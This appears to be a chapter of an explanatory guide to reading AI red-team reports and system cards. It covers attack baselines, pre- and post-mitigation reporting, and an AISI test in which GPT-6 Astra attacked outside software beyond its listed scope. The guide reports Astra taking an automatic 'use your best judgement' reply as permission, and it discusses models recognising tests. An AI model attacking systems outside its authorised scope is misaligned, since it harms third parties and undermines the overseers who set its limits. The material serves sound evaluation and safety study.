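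Running both suites indefinitely takes a lot of time, since a single METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. A team can get most of the benefit by running both suites on several models, including the strongest available, and then retiring the old suite except for its anchors. METR still displays its old series, which ends in November 2025, beside the current one.

A red team should start the overlap while the old suite can still separate the best models. After the switch, it should measure a new baseline for any model it continues to attack, because a converted score is less precise. If an old model is no longer available and its score has to be converted, the report should label the score as converted and give its interval.

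## Judging a published red-team report by its baselines

Most readers of a red-team report can't rerun its tests, but they can compare the attack success rate (ASR) with the baseline. The table applies when the baseline measures the model's ability, for instance by testing it on benign twins or with the safeguards off.

| Baseline | Attacked score | Conclusion it supports | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
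| High | High | The model can do the harm, and the attack gets it to | Send the unmodified request as often as the attack; read a sample of the successes |
| High | Low | The model or its filters resisted these attacks | Adapt the attack to this model and allow more tries; confirm that the attack reached the model |
| Low | Low | None about resistance, because the model may have been unable to do the harm | Improve the elicitation; count attempts; retest when the model or its tools improve |
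| Low | High | Probably a measurement fault, such as a weak baseline, twins that are too hard or a lenient judge | Measure the baseline again with equal effort; check the successes by hand |

If the baseline is instead the score on the same harmful requests without a jailbreak, a successful jailbreak normally comes with a low baseline and a high score under attack.

No general cut-off separates a high success rate from a low one. A rate of 5% may be tolerable for insulting jokes and far too high for working malware, so testers should set the threshold before they see the results.

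### The 2025 argument for reporting both scores

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. The "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing, and the "post-mitigation" model has its refusal training and filters. Testing without safeguards estimates what a criminal could do with stolen weights or a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. Testing with safeguards estimates what people can get through ordinary access. The researchers describe four cases:

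- If the model has no dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, the developer can probably offer it online or publish its weights.
- If it has no dangerous abilities but refuses poorly, release may still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model.
- If it has dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, the developer may offer restricted online access. It should keep the weights secure and not let customers fine-tune the model until its safeguards are highly reliable.
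- If it has dangerous abilities and refuses poorly, the developer should not release it in any form yet.

They illustrated the idea with four models of the time. They measured ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o turn such questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models complied with 10–15%.

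The conclusions depend heavily on the thresholds. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues call an accuracy above 60% and a compliance rate above 20% too high, but say both limits are arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeds both limits, while o1 exceeds only the accuracy limit. If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four models might be fit for release. The compliance rates are also imprecise because they come from only 39 requests. A model that complied with five of them would have a rate of 13%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 27%, so its true rate could be on either side of the 20% limit. The requests contained no jailbreak, so the low rates show that three of the models usually refused a plain request but are weak evidence of how they would respond to an attack. Bowen and colleagues ask developers to test that separately.

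Their survey of company practice is now mainly of historical interest. It covered models from 2024 and early 2025:

- OpenAI gave detailed results for o1 both with and without safeguards.
- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without stating how often they refused, and gave no results with safeguards.
- Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although customers could fine-tune it on any data they liked.
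- Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in one sentence. In its cybersecurity tests, models "without guardrails" still refused some requests.
- Alibaba published a brief test of refusals for Qwen, and DeepSeek published no safety tests for its V3 model.

### What recent system cards disclose

A system card is a document where a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. A reader should check it for the version tested, the safeguards that were on, and a score measured without an attack.

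Anthropic now discloses much more than it did in 2025. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes no-attack scores and identifies the tests that used a helpful-only version. It also reports exploit tests with and without safeguards, but the two sets of tests used different tasks.

OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in a configuration that ordinary customers don't get, noting that the results reflect "Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration". That is a sensible choice for a capability baseline. But dividing the public product's attack success rate by that score would not isolate the model's willingness, because the product's filters also affect the success rate.

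A model can change between its tests and its release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's card for the two models, which launched in November 2026. OpenAI found that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Jailbreak results from before that adjustment are for versions that no customer has used. When AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

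Safeguards can also distort comparisons with a rival. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) adds that the comparison excludes nine tasks on which Fable had handed over to a substitute model. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing ability, but a customer who wants to know which product completes more work would want them counted.

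The same checks apply to cards from Google, xAI and any other developer.

### Astra and Sol in AISI's test

Bowen and colleagues concede that their proposal addresses people who misuse a model and barely covers models that do harm unprompted. AISI tested for unprompted harm in September 2026. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking challenges in a simulation. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and most runs began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers tested whether the model would attack outside software unrelated to its task.

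Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test of 100 scenarios, each run five times for up to 200 turns. A run counted if the model reached the last stage of a supply chain attack, even if the final step was then blocked. Pre-release GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

The 22.9-point gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance. It would be more than four standard errors even if the five runs of each scenario counted as one.

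The rates do not describe the released product, because AISI switched off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Souly and colleagues think these filters would probably have stopped much of it. The scenarios were also written to provoke this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary work.

In the runs behind the 29.2%, the instructions listed what was in scope but did not explicitly rule out the internet, so the news report's headline, which says Astra acted "despite being told not to", also needs careful reading. In a separate test, the researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, and those four are the clearest cases of Astra acting against its instructions.

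### Greater ability or greater readiness

Astra may have attacked more often because it had a stronger tendency to go outside its task, or because it was better at getting past the obstacles. The most useful control would be to run the same simulated scenarios but tell each model that the outside software is a permitted target, then record how often each one reaches the last stage.

Suppose Astra reached the last stage in 60% of authorised runs and Sol in 15%. Dividing each unrequested rate by the matching authorised rate gives estimated attempt rates of 49% for Astra and 42% for Sol, so nearly all of the gap between their unrequested rates would come from ability. If Sol had instead reached the last stage in 55% of authorised runs, its estimated attempt rate would be only 11%, and most of the gap would come from readiness to try.

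The main results include no control of this kind. Other tests show that Astra is the more capable hacker, but by different margins. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, and the scores here come from The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. The models attacked Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, with safeguards disabled. The run count comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

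Astra's rate of unrequested attacks was 4.6 times Sol's. The last column divides 4.6 by Astra's advantage on each test. The result is the part of the gap that would be left to attribute to readiness if that test measured the relevant ability.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Astra's advantage | Left for readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 4.5 times | 1.0 times |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.0 times | 2.3 times |
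| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs | No finite ratio | Cannot be calculated |

Ability explains the whole gap or only a small part of it, depending on the test. None of these tests requires exactly the same steps as AISI's scenarios. OpenAI also suspected that material from ExploitBench had leaked into training data, and Astra's score on that test has reached the ceiling.

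AISI did publish some evidence about readiness. The sentence about scope did not change Astra's ability, so the drop from 26 attacks to 4 shows that Astra could often refrain from attacking when the limits were explicit. Souly and colleagues also show how many runs reached each stage, which helps separate models that never started from models that started and got stuck. They add that some runs ended at an early stage because the model ran out of turns, so a model that needed fewer turns would score higher even if it were no more willing.

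In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the test on eight models and got similar rates of 32% for Astra, 7% for Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. They then read the models' reasoning to see why runs had stopped short of an attack. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its 0% is weak evidence of restraint. Sol mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. If that reasoning stopped it, Sol's low rate reflects restraint more than inability, and Astra was more willing to attack. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical obstacles might partly explain why Sol and Astra had higher rates than GPT-5.5.

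The models' beliefs about the test also complicate the results. Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and Sol said so in 24%. Astra may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt. It also often asked for permission first, which Sol never did. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked in 82% of runs and always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Adding a condition with a clear "no" as the reply would show how many attacks depended on that message.

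OpenAI reports the opposite order from its own tests, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with the standard safeguards off, Astra never exceeded its authority and Sol did so in 48% of cases, according to The Insider. Astra is the stronger hacker, so its zero probably wasn't due to inability. It may have shown restraint, or it may have recognised the test. The conflicting results come from different scenarios and count different things, since a model can exceed its authority long before it completes an attack. Both can therefore be correct, and neither shows that one model is safer in general.

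Astra was probably both more capable and more inclined to act in AISI's scenarios, but the published data aren't enough to determine how much of the gap came from each.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Some people object that detailed results would help criminals choose a model or a method. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers could at least state whether a model has crossed a threshold, and share the details confidentially with government institutes, which would publish summaries. This protects the sensitive material, but readers who learn only that a model is below the threshold can't tell how far below it is. The tasks and attack prompts are usually more dangerous than the scores, so a developer can publish both percentages and withhold the prompts.

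Most of the cost of a second set of tests is in preparation. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so a dozen runs would cost about $2,000. Once the tasks exist, repeating them with different safeguards is cheap. This is less true of tests by human red-teamers, who have to be paid for every hour.

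Bowen and colleagues argue that planning requires both refusal rates and a measure of ability without safeguards, even when one result is good. A developer may also argue that refusals don't matter if the model lacks the dangerous ability, and that the ability doesn't matter if the safeguards are reliable. But refusal rates show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model, and ability without safeguards shows what the model could do if they fail.

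Companies have trade secrets to protect, and a helpful-only model is itself worth stealing, so Bowen and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements and strict limits on access. They also point to Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the authorities evaluate general-purpose models, with access to the source code if necessary. This secrecy can work as long as the public summary contains numbers. Without them, readers get something like Meta's single sentence about Llama 3.1.

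In 2025, independent evaluators mostly had access only to models with safeguards on, so they couldn't report how the models performed without them. That has partly changed. AISI tested Astra without its cyber classifiers and could read its full reasoning. OpenAI says AISI also disabled the classifiers in an earlier evaluation "to measure underlying capability". But AISI is a government body, and most researchers don't have this kind of access. They can still use harmless questions that don't trigger the safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues did with chemistry, and report the score as a lower bound on ability.

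### A reader's checklist

1. Which exact version did the testers use, and is it the one on sale?
2. Which safeguards were on in each condition? Did a substitute model answer any requests?
3. Is there a score without the attack, on the same tasks or on matched ones?
4. Did both conditions get the same prompts, tools, number of tries and computing budget?
5. Did the same judge score both, and did people check its verdicts?
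6. How many separate tasks were there, and how wide are the intervals?
7. In the failed runs, did the model refuse, miss the attack, or try and fail?
8. Did the model show signs of recognising a test or a simulation?
9. Does the headline figure come from the condition that the headline describes?
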